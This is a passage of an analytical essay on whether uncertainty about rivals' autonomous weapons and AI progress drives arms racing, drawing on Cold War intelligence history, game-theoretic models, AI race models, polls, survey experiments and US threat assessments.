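Judging autonomous weapons resembles judging Soviet bombers and missiles in some ways. Analysts may end up guessing from the PLA's parades, as they did from the 1955 air display, and a few drones photographed at one base could mislead them just as the 30 Bisons did. A state may also test a weapon for years without buying many, as the Soviets did with their first ICBM. But satellite images would help less with autonomous weapons. They resolved the missile gap because ICBM launchers were large and stayed in place. Analysts might be able to count drone launchers in such images, but they could not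 tell from them whether the drones choose their own targets.

Biopreparat is the best example of military work behind a civilian front, and American analysts underestimated it. In the bomber and missile gaps, by contrast, ordinary military secrecy alone led them to greatly overestimate weapons that had no civilian disguise. Biopreparat also breached a treaty, so the Soviet Union had to hide the whole programme. China faces no such ban on autonomous weapons, and it openly promotes military-civil fusion and shows its drones to the public. Foreign analysts already know that Chinese civilian firms work for the PLA, whereas Western analysts in the 1970s did not know that Biopreparat worked for the Soviet military.

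## Formal models of arming under uncertainty

The Cold War cases leave a gap in the argument about fear, because historians can't say how many bombers and missiles the United States would have built with accurate figures for Soviet forces. Game theorists instead specify what each state wants and what it can see, then work out what it will do. Their models can show whether ignorance about a rival is enough to make a peaceful state arm, but not whether any real state armed for that reason.

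### A game between two states

The political scientist Robert Jervis modeled the security dilemma as a stag hunt in 1978, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) recount in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Each state in this game likes mutual restraint best, but would rather arm if it expects its rival to.

The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell goes to the state and the second to its rival.

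| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival arms. If the state arms, it gets 2 with probability p and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − p. If it restrains, it gets 0 with probability p and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 4p. Arming is the better choice when

3 − p > 4 − 4p, or p > 1/3.

The state therefore arms even if it thinks its rival will probably restrain, because it loses more by wrongly restraining than by wrongly arming. Arming against a rival that restrains lowers its payoff by 1 (it gets 3 when it could have had 4), while restraining against a rival that arms lowers it by 2. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 1/(1 + 2). If the payoff for being caught unarmed were −7, the second loss would be 9 and the threshold would fall to 1/10. A ministry that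 plans for the worst case behaves much like a state with that payoff.

Other payoffs ranked in the same order can make a state much less willing to arm. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to build superintelligent AI as a "trust dilemma", another name for this game. Its payoffs are 10 each if both sides cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The paper's description requires 2 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, although its table, read in the usual way, has these two reversed. With the payoffs from the description, a state should cooperate unless it thinks the probability that its rival will defect is at least 8/9. A modeller can thus make a state more or less willing to arm by choosing the numbers, and there is no agreed way to measure them for autonomous weapons.

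The order of the payoffs matters even more. If the payoff from arming alone were 5, the state would do better by arming no matter what its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The state would then arm regardless of what it learned about the rival's weapons.

### What a civilian drone industry reveals

Suppose now that the state cannot see whether its rival has an autonomous weapons programme, but can see whether it has a strong civilian drone industry. Rivals with a programme arm and rivals without one restrain. Of the rivals with a programme, 90 percent have such an industry. So do 60 percent of the harmless ones, since farmers and film-makers buy drones too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the state's suspicion once it has seen the industry:

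new suspicion = (0.9 × prior) / (0.9 × prior + 0.6 × (1 − prior)).

A state with a prior suspicion of 0.2 updates to 0.18/0.66, or 0.27, which is below 1/3, so it does not arm. A state that starts at 0.3 updates to 0.27/0.69, or 0.39, so it arms. Both states looked at the same factories and reasoned correctly, but they acted differently because one was slightly more suspicious beforehand.

The industry is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds of a programme by only 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). A state that sees it switches from restraint to arming only if it previously put the probability of a programme between 1/4 and 1/3. A trial in which drones without a radio link attack vehicles might be stronger evidence. If observers saw such a trial in 90 percent of rivals with a programme and 10 percent of those without one, it would multiply the odds by nine.

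| Prior suspicion | Sign | Suspicion after seeing it | Chance of arming against a harmless rival | Chance of arming against a rival with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Weak | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Weak | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | Sharp | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | Sharp | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two states behave identically once they have the sharp sign. The more suspicious state's chance of arming against a harmless rival falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. But the more trusting state, which never armed on the weak sign, now arms 26 percent of the time by its own estimate, usually because its rival has a programme. Better intelligence would therefore make some governments less likely to arm and others more likely, and its effect on the total number of weapons depends on how suspicious they were to begin with.

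These numbers also bear on the weakest part of the argument about fear, the claim that concealment distorts threat assessments. If every rival had a drone industry, seeing one would not change the state's suspicion. Even when the industry is a weak sign, a state that reasons correctly does not overrate its rivals on average. The suspicious state raises its estimate to 0.39 when it sees the industry and lowers it to 0.10 when it doesn't, and the average, weighted by how often it expects each, is still 0.3. Yet it arms against 60 percent of harmless rivals. Fear can therefore drive arming even if analysts exaggerate nothing, provided that being surprised would do enough harm.

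Errors in reasoning can also lead a state to arm. Suppose the trusting state wrongly believes that only 30 percent of harmless rivals have a strong drone industry. Its suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and it arms. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they took ambitious Soviet research in cybernetics as a sign of government commitment. Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. If the state treats a boom in drone factories and a boom in drone patents as two independent, equally weak signs, its suspicion reaches 0.36, which is just enough to make it arm. But both booms may have the same civilian cause, in which case the second adds no new evidence.

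### How fear spreads from a few states to all

So far the rival's choice has been fixed, but a real rival also has to guess what the other state will do. Andrew Kydd added this kind of uncertainty to the stag hunt in 1997. Baliga and Sjöström summarise his model as having "greedy" states, which want war, and "security seekers", which want peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. With the payoffs above, security seekers can safely hold back as long as fewer than a third of possible rivals are greedy and they trust other security seekers to hold back too.

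Baliga and Sjöström replaced the two types with a continuous range, and the result is much bleaker. Each government knows how reluctant it is to arm, whether for financial, political or moral reasons, but not how reluctant its rival is. A few governments are so willing to arm that they do so whatever the rival does. Others are almost as willing, and the small chance of meeting one of the first group is enough to make them arm. This gives a third group a reason to arm, and so on.

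The process can be fast. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that being caught unarmed costs 2, and that arming alone brings a gain of 0.01. A government that expects its rival to arm with probability p will itself arm if its cost is below

(1 − p) × 0.01 + p × 2.

At first, only the 1 percent of governments with costs below 0.01 want to arm. Once the others take these into account, 3 percent want to arm. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 7, 15, 31 and 62 percent, and then to all governments. Nearly all of them would have preferred mutual restraint, and each knows that its rival probably would too.

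Baliga and Sjöström prove that fear spreads to every government if the distribution of costs meets their multiplier condition. The condition requires that, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs of c or less, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least c. It fails when low costs are rare. If the share of governments with costs below c is c squared, and arming alone brings a gain of 0.1, then 1 percent again arm regardless of what they expect others to do, but the fear stops spreading at just under 2 percent. All governments might still arm if they all expected it, but this outcome would no longer be inevitable.

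A civilian drone industry could lower the cost of arming as well as conceal it. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state with access to former Soviet expertise and material can build nuclear weapons much more cheaply. A state with drone factories and robotics engineers can presumably arm cheaply too, so its rivals have to take seriously the chance that it will. When more states can arm cheaply, fear spreads more easily, even if outsiders can inspect every factory.

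In this model, governments cannot see each other's willingness to arm, so an exact count of a rival's drones would not necessarily reassure them. The spiral cannot start if both sides know that one of them has little wish to arm. But every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even an aggressive one has a reason to claim that it is peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way for talk to work despite this. Before deciding whether to arm, each government declares itself a dove or a hawk. The most aggressive governments call themselves doves so they can arm against an unsuspecting rival, while the peaceful majority call themselves doves sincerely. Governments in between call themselves hawks, because they most want to match whatever the rival does. If both declare themselves hawks, both refrain from arming, since each has revealed that it is not one of the most aggressive. If one declares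 itself a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. If both declare themselves doves, the peaceful ones refrain from arming and risk being deceived. When governments that always arm are rare enough, talk cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

Their example of deception is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his navy to 35 percent of the size of Britain's but did not intend to keep to the limit. They also warn that talk does not help if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game then tends to be a prisoner's dilemma. Autonomous weapons that made surprise attacks much more effective would therefore weaken the case for this kind of diplomacy.

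### When doubt takes the place of weapons

In Jervis's game, doubt about a rival gives a state a reason to arm. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a case where doubt lets a state avoid arming. A small power may or may not have built advanced weapons, and it can refuse inspections. A big power then decides whether to attack it. Some leaders of the big power would never attack, some always would, and some are opportunists who would attack only if they thought the small power was probably unarmed.

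With full inspections, the opportunists attack whenever the inspectors find nothing, so the small power has a strong reason to build weapons. Without inspections, the big power cannot base its decision on what the small power actually has. Secret weapons then don't deter an attack and help only once one has begun, so the small power gains less from them and is less likely to build them.

Baliga and Sjöström's result depends on several conditions. Weapons must be cheap enough that the small power would have tried to build them under inspection, since otherwise secrecy would not prevent any arming. Leaders who always attack must not be too common. Some small powers must actually hide weapons, or opportunists would ignore the bluff. A state that has weapons must also have a reason not to show them. In the model, it fears that the big power will take it for a reckless regime that might pass them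 to terrorists.

Ambiguity also causes mistakes, since an opportunist may attack a small power that turns out to be armed. This can leave the small power worse off, even when the big power benefits from there being fewer weapons. One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt for fear of emboldening his enemies. His bluff may have saved him the cost of a weapons programme, but Iraq was still invaded.

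Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a state with two enemies. One would attack if the state were weak, and the other would attack preemptively if the state were becoming strong. Staying vague about its military capacity can then be the state's best policy, depending on how aggressive the enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is.

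This reasoning suits a small state facing invasion better than it suits China or the United States. China may well gain from uncertainty about its undersea vehicles, but it has many other ways to deter an attack and is building the vehicles anyway. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power already has advanced weapons and chooses only whether to attack. In reality it could also respond to doubt by buying more weapons, so a state that bluffs to avoid buying a drone fleet might lead another state to buy one.

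### Knowing a rival's place in a race

In other models, a race is already under way, and the question is whether the competitors behave more safely when they can see each other's progress. Most are about companies developing AI, and the models' results seem to contradict one another.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

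With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half of it. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. The first row below averages the results over all possible capability draws. The second row applies the same formulas to teams that are less averse to losing, in a race where lowering safety matters more than capability.

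| Chance of disaster with two teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases danger, and total ignorance is the safest condition in both rows. But in that condition a team doesn't know its own capability, whereas a defence ministry usually has at least a rough idea of what its own drones can do. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where learning about rivals can increase or reduce the danger. In the second row, publicity reduces it.

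Public information about capabilities can tempt a leader to cut corners, but it may also help competitors reach an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less painful, so teams take fewer risks. When all capabilities were public, teams were often willing to accept a wider range of pledges.

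In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Unlike the competitors in the earlier race, these firms can slow down. If the leading firm's capability outruns safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by keeping pace with safety research. But each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, so each is tempted to speed ahead in secret. By the time the rival notices, the firm that cheated has a lead equal to the lag times the difference between its speed and that of safety research.

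The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research. In one worked case, a firm's profits rise by 2 for each unit of its own capability and fall by 1 for each unit of its rival's. Safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. One unit of time is how long a firm at top speed takes to gain one unit of capability. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, restraint cannot last, however short the lag. At a risk of 0.6, it can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.09 units, and at 0.9 the limit is about 0.61. At 1 or above, restraint can last whatever the lag, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Openness that shortens the lag can therefore make restraint possible, but both firms may still race if each expects the other to.

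*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, complicates this result. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, and some rivals will never stop. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, since neither gains by stopping unnoticed. Faster news can also do harm. If two firms have agreed to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to continue briefly to check that the other has really stopped, and checking takes less time when news travels faster.

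In one example, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, racing is the only outcome. Below about 0.6, it makes sense for a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will follow quickly. Monitoring may therefore have to improve a great deal before it helps.

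In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the economist Haotian Ding (November 2026) models how an honest and useful warning can speed up a rival's research. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. A public warning helps others protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor also learns that the laboratory is probably ahead, and may bring forward its own research to catch up.

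Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a warning prompts a competitor to speed up, so they stay silent more often, which makes a warning a weaker sign of progress. Suppose that 60 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the competitor speeds up only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced. Enough advanced laboratories then stay silent that exactly half of the laboratories that give warnings are advanced, and the competitor speeds up after only some warnings. Paying laboratories to report brings more warnings but also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one. Ding shows that warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident when preventing a shared accident is the laboratory's only reason to speak, because it would stay silent if the competitor's haste added more risk than the warning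 removed.

### Which assumptions fit autonomous weapons

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, nobody can stop, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can respond only by taking more risks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and later punish cheating, so detecting it early helps them both. In Ding's model, the competitor decides once whether to hurry, and the laboratory cannot bargain with it or punish it.

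Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a single prize, which fits autonomous weapons badly. Many armies can own good drones at the same time, and an advantage in targeting software may last only until the enemy learns how to fool it. The corner-cutting the model describes is more realistic, because a government that believed a rival was close behind might well test its weapons less. The Pentagon has already cut its testing staff, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to China.

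Rival states watch each other for years and adjust as they go, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to AI competition between the United States and China. For autonomous weapons, though, two of their assumptions are doubtful. One is that both sides risk a shared disaster. Malfunctioning drones could start a war that neither side wants, but the danger would come mostly from deploying them, and defence ministries may think the risk is small. If it is small, restraint fails in the model however short the detection lag.

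The other doubtful assumption is that each firm eventually sees exactly what its rival has done. The public still doesn't know whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacked without human control in 2020, so the lag for software may be indefinite. Civilian industry also produces false alarms, which neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes. The omission is serious because, in the middle range of risk, the firms deter each other from cheating by threatening to race permanently once they detect it. If states responded the same way to evidence as weak as a drone industry, a harmless rival would probably set off a permanent race before long.

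Ding's model assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If the leader were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the competitor. Drone makers can buy the chips and download much of the software, so catching up is realistic, and a military that sees evidence of a rival's lead is more likely to work harder than to give up. The warning has no close military equivalent, because armies rarely publish verified evidence that their own weapons are dangerous. A parade or a successful strike reveals progress but does not help anyone prevent accidents.

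The argument about fear depends most on the order of the payoffs in Jervis's game. It holds only if governments prefer mutual restraint to being the only one armed. Some states may want these weapons whatever their rivals do, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Learning that a rival has none would not persuade them to stop, though it might persuade them to buy less.

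## Experiments and surveys on reactions to a rival's progress

In the formal models, a state arms once it thinks its rival is likely enough to arm. Researchers have tested whether people respond the same way by telling them about a rival's weapons and asking what their own country should do. Most of the subjects were ordinary Americans, who could support new weapons without giving anything up.

### Two polls, seven years apart

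In August 2018 Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, then repeated the question with the words "if we know adversaries already are developing them" added. Gallup asked a similar pair of questions about autonomous weapons in 2025, as Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

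| Poll | What the question said about rivals | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | Nothing | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings, 2018 | Adversaries are already developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Nothing | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

(The last column for Gallup follows by subtraction.)

Mentioning a rival raised support by 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other. The share who were unsure hardly changed, so the net gain came from a drop in opposition. Strong support in the Gallup poll rose from 12 to 25 percent.

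Brookings asked about AI for warfare in general, and far more of its respondents had no opinion, so the table does not show that Americans became more favorable to these weapons between 2018 and 2025. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compared surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 and found that opposition to military uses of AI had slightly increased.

Small changes in a question can shift answers as much as mentioning a rival does. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults, taken that February during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Without any mention of a rival, 49 percent chose a middle option, researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21 percent favoured deployment. In total, 70 percent favoured at least research, well above the 39 percent who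 told Gallup they supported development.

Brookings also asked the same people both questions, and some may have changed their answer because they thought a change was expected. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups different information and comparing their answers.

### Survey experiments on rivals, allies and enemies

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports one of the earliest of these experiments on autonomous weapons. Respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives, supported them more than respondents who got no context. In a later lecture, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude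 Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That seems exaggerated, since a third of Gallup's respondents still opposed the weapons after hearing that other nations had moved first.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticized Horowitz's wording on the blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that his scenarios encouraged people to assume the weapons were necessary and worked well. None of the scenarios mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater risk of war, worries that respondents to her survey had raised unprompted. She thought the best evidence in his study came from the people given no context, of whom 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them.

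In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz pointed out that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than others. He left out scenarios in which the weapons did worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to begin with. He wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He also argued that most people know little about the subject and form their views from what politicians and campaigners tell them.

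Carpenter and Horowitz argued mainly about whether the weapons offend the "public conscience", a phrase from the laws of war. Horowitz's method suits a study of fear better, because a government seeking money for drones will describe them much as he did. But Carpenter's complaint still applies to the polls. Their questions stated that a rival was arming but did not mention that arming in response might make things worse.

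*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. GovAI registered its analysis in advance, according to its full report (GovAI, 2019). All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. In one version, a senior official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would end in a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all people.

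The official's appeal made little difference. Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, according to GovAI, while Hawking's had little effect. Such different effects from two similar warnings are odd, so the result for Musk needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The official's result is also hard to interpret, because all the groups had already heard that China was racing and the appeal may have added nothing new.

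A newer study, *AI on the Battlefield?*, more directly addresses how people react to a rival's progress. It surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons, which raised support for the weapons. The study concludes that security concerns can override people's opposition to a weapon they would otherwise consider taboo.

However, support rose whether the countries were rivals or allies, and Americans have little reason to fear an ally's drones. Some respondents may have inferred that the weapons were useful because friendly governments wanted them, or that the taboo was already broken. Others may have assumed that the allies knew of a threat. Only this last explanation has much to do with fear, so at least part of the effect of hearing about a rival may also come from imitation.

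The news about competitors did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. GovAI's respondents had also seen little conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. Their views on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). People who want their country to match a rival's weapons may therefore be willing to accept a treaty that limits both sides.

Evidence from outside the United States is scarce. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected people similarly in all four countries, but the enemy's identity had no significant effect.

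This result is compatible with the other studies, even though an aggressive state sounds more like a rival to be feared than a terrorist group does. Rosendorf and colleagues asked about *using* autonomous weapons against one of these two enemies. They did not vary whether the enemy had such weapons itself or was about to get them. A person could be indifferent between the two targets and still want more drones on hearing that China had built some. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than people in the other three countries, but it is unknown how they would react to news of American progress.

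### Who supports military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The survey covered six uses of military AI, from software that advises on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

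Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI in general is beneficial. Hawkishness, a readiness to use military force in international disputes, came second. This suggests that fear of rivals was not the main source of support, since such fear should make views about other countries matter more than views about AI. There was some sign of fear in Europe, where people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States were more supportive.

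They had also expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but found the opposite. They suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a strategic necessity, perhaps because they expect others to have it. That would fit the argument about fear well, but the survey can't show that the worry came first, and it measured distrust of Russia without asking what people thought Russia had built. The survey data in *AI on the Battlefield?* have a similar limitation. People who perceived competition from other countries were more likely to support lethal AI weapons, but they might have formed either opinion first or taken both from the same politicians.

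### A race between two players

Unlike survey respondents, players in a laboratory game can lose money through their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, 44 percent of them from South Africa, and had them play in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

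In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and the players split the prize if they tied. They also earned points in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
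|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Cutting corners once could greatly raise a player's score. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with the maximum risk at 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10 percent chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. The other player finishes with 8.6.

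Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the rest of their findings are more tentative.

Players' clearest tendency was to copy their rivals. When players had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the figure was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

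The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one of the two fullest models, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the player's opening move, the increase was about a quarter and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Simpler models that ignored these combinations of position and previous choice found no significant effect of position.

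Fernández Domingos and Han say that their results should not be read as cause and effect. The game also differs from the situation in the argument about fear, which assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint. In any single round of the game, a player earned more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival did, so even a player who felt no fear had a good reason to choose it. Players also didn't have to guess how the race stood, because the screen showed them the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

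### What people do when they cannot tell

The polls and survey experiments have the same limitation, which is that respondents are told what the rival is doing, sometimes explicitly, as when Brookings asked them to suppose that "we know". A government watching China's drone industry doesn't have that information.

The polls did, in a sense, include people who were uncertain, because one question didn't mention rivals and left respondents to guess what rivals were doing. Those respondents supported the weapons less than people who were told that rivals had moved first, as one would expect if people care what rivals do. None of these polls included a question about what the country should do if rivals were known to have no such weapons, which would be needed to find out whether uncertainty makes people assume the worst. If support among uncertain people were close to the 53 percent that Gallup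 found when other nations moved first, and far above support when rivals were known to have no such weapons, it would suggest that uncertain people were planning for the worst.

In GovAI's survey, Americans rated AI research in either the United States or China. About 46 percent of those asked about American research rated it above average or best in the world, as did 52 percent of those asked about Chinese research. GovAI considered both countries world leaders and concluded that Americans underestimated both. GovAI also cites an estimate that China's AI capability was about half of America's. If that estimate was right, respondents seem to have overrated China relative to the United States.

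Two older experiments did vary the uncertainty itself. McDermott and Cowden (2001), in *The effects of uncertainty and sex in a crisis simulation game*, had 100 students play the leaders of two countries in dispute over an island with newly discovered oil. They randomly varied the certainty of the information players received about the other side's forces. Over four rounds the players bought weapons, sent each other messages and decided whether to go to war. Uncertainty had no effect on how many weapons they bought or how aggressively they behaved. Men bought more weapons than women and were more aggressive at every stage.

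McDermott, Cowden and Koopman (2002), in *Framing, Uncertainty, and Hostile Communications in a Crisis Experiment*, reached a similar result in another simulation. They separated uncertainty about the characteristics of particular weapons from ambiguity about what the weapons could do overall. This is roughly the difference between not knowing a drone's range and not knowing whether it can choose its own targets. Neither detectably affected military spending, but spending did vary with whether players were aiming for superiority or parity and with the tone of the opponent's messages.

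These studies are the most direct tests of the argument about fear, and they count against it, though not conclusively. The first study had only fifty pairs of students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The players were also in a crisis, with an opponent who openly wanted the same oil, and may have thought they needed weapons whatever the other side had. The argument about autonomous weapons concerns years of peacetime buying, when a government can more easily hold back.

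Students may also behave differently from the people who advise on weapons, but there is very little research on how officers or officials react to a rival's progress in autonomy. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, one of the few recent experiments on officers and military AI, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge examples whose features vary at random, to learn what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions. He did not test what they would buy if they thought China was ahead, and no published wargame appears to have tested that either. Armed forces play many wargames in private, but a game that officers play once, with no comparison group, could not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

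### An experiment that would vary the uncertainty

A better test would keep the rival the same and vary only how well participants can observe it. Each participant would play for real money against a computer rival and decide whether to arm. The payoffs could match the stag hunt in the formal models, where arming is the better choice once the chance that the rival arms exceeds one in three. Participants would know how common armed rivals were, say 20 percent in some sessions and 30 percent in others.

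The researcher would tell one group outright whether the rival had armed. A second group would learn whether the rival had held a trial of drones without radio links, the sharp sign in those models, and a third only whether it had a strong civilian drone industry, the weak one. Each sign would be as reliable as it was there. People who reasoned correctly and wanted the highest average payoff would arm this often:

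| Share of rivals that are armed | Told outright | Sharp sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 69% |

Weak evidence should more than double arming in the suspicious sessions and eliminate it in the trusting ones. An experimenter who mixed trusting and suspicious people might therefore find little average effect of uncertainty, even if uncertainty had changed most people's decisions. This could partly explain why McDermott and her colleagues found no effect.

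Before deciding what to do, participants would also estimate the chance that their rival was armed, with a bonus for accuracy. This would help show whether they armed because they misjudged the rival or because they were cautious, which is hard to tell in historical cases. In the trusting sessions, the correct estimate for participants who see a drone industry is 27 percent. Those who armed after estimating 45 percent would have misjudged the rival, while those who armed after estimating 27 percent would have judged the rival correctly and armed out of caution.

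A fourth group would see a sign that is exactly as reliable as the drone industry but is described as activity at a closed military base. If this group armed as often as the third, that would suggest that civilian technology is no more frightening than ordinary secrecy.

The researcher would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in arming from 34 to 44 percent. Recruiting that many people online is affordable. A war college probably could not supply that many officers, so a military version would have to ask each officer to make many decisions, each about a different rival.

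## Government threat assessments and the spending they justify

Experiments can isolate how uncertainty affects students or volunteers, but evidence about governments has to come from threat estimates and budgets. The US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, and the Pentagon sends Congress a yearly report on China's military. If fear of hidden Chinese progress in autonomy had led the United States to arm, one would expect alarming estimates to come before new spending. The public versions are only a partial guide because the classified ones may be more or less alarming.

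### American estimates of Chinese autonomy

The latest threat assessment from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) has very little on autonomous weapons. Its two pages on AI list greater autonomy for uncrewed vehicles among the things AI has the "potential" to bring. It calls China the most capable competitor in AI, but its pages on China's strategy, Taiwan and East Asia do not mention autonomous weapons. The assessment does mention them in a passage on Ukraine, where it credits "remotely operated or autonomous weapons systems" with forcing both armies to adapt within weeks, but it does not distinguish the remotely operated systems from the autonomous ones.

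Elsewhere in the document, the agencies use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how sure they are of their judgements. They use no such words in the pages on AI, so readers cannot tell how sure they are of the judgements there.

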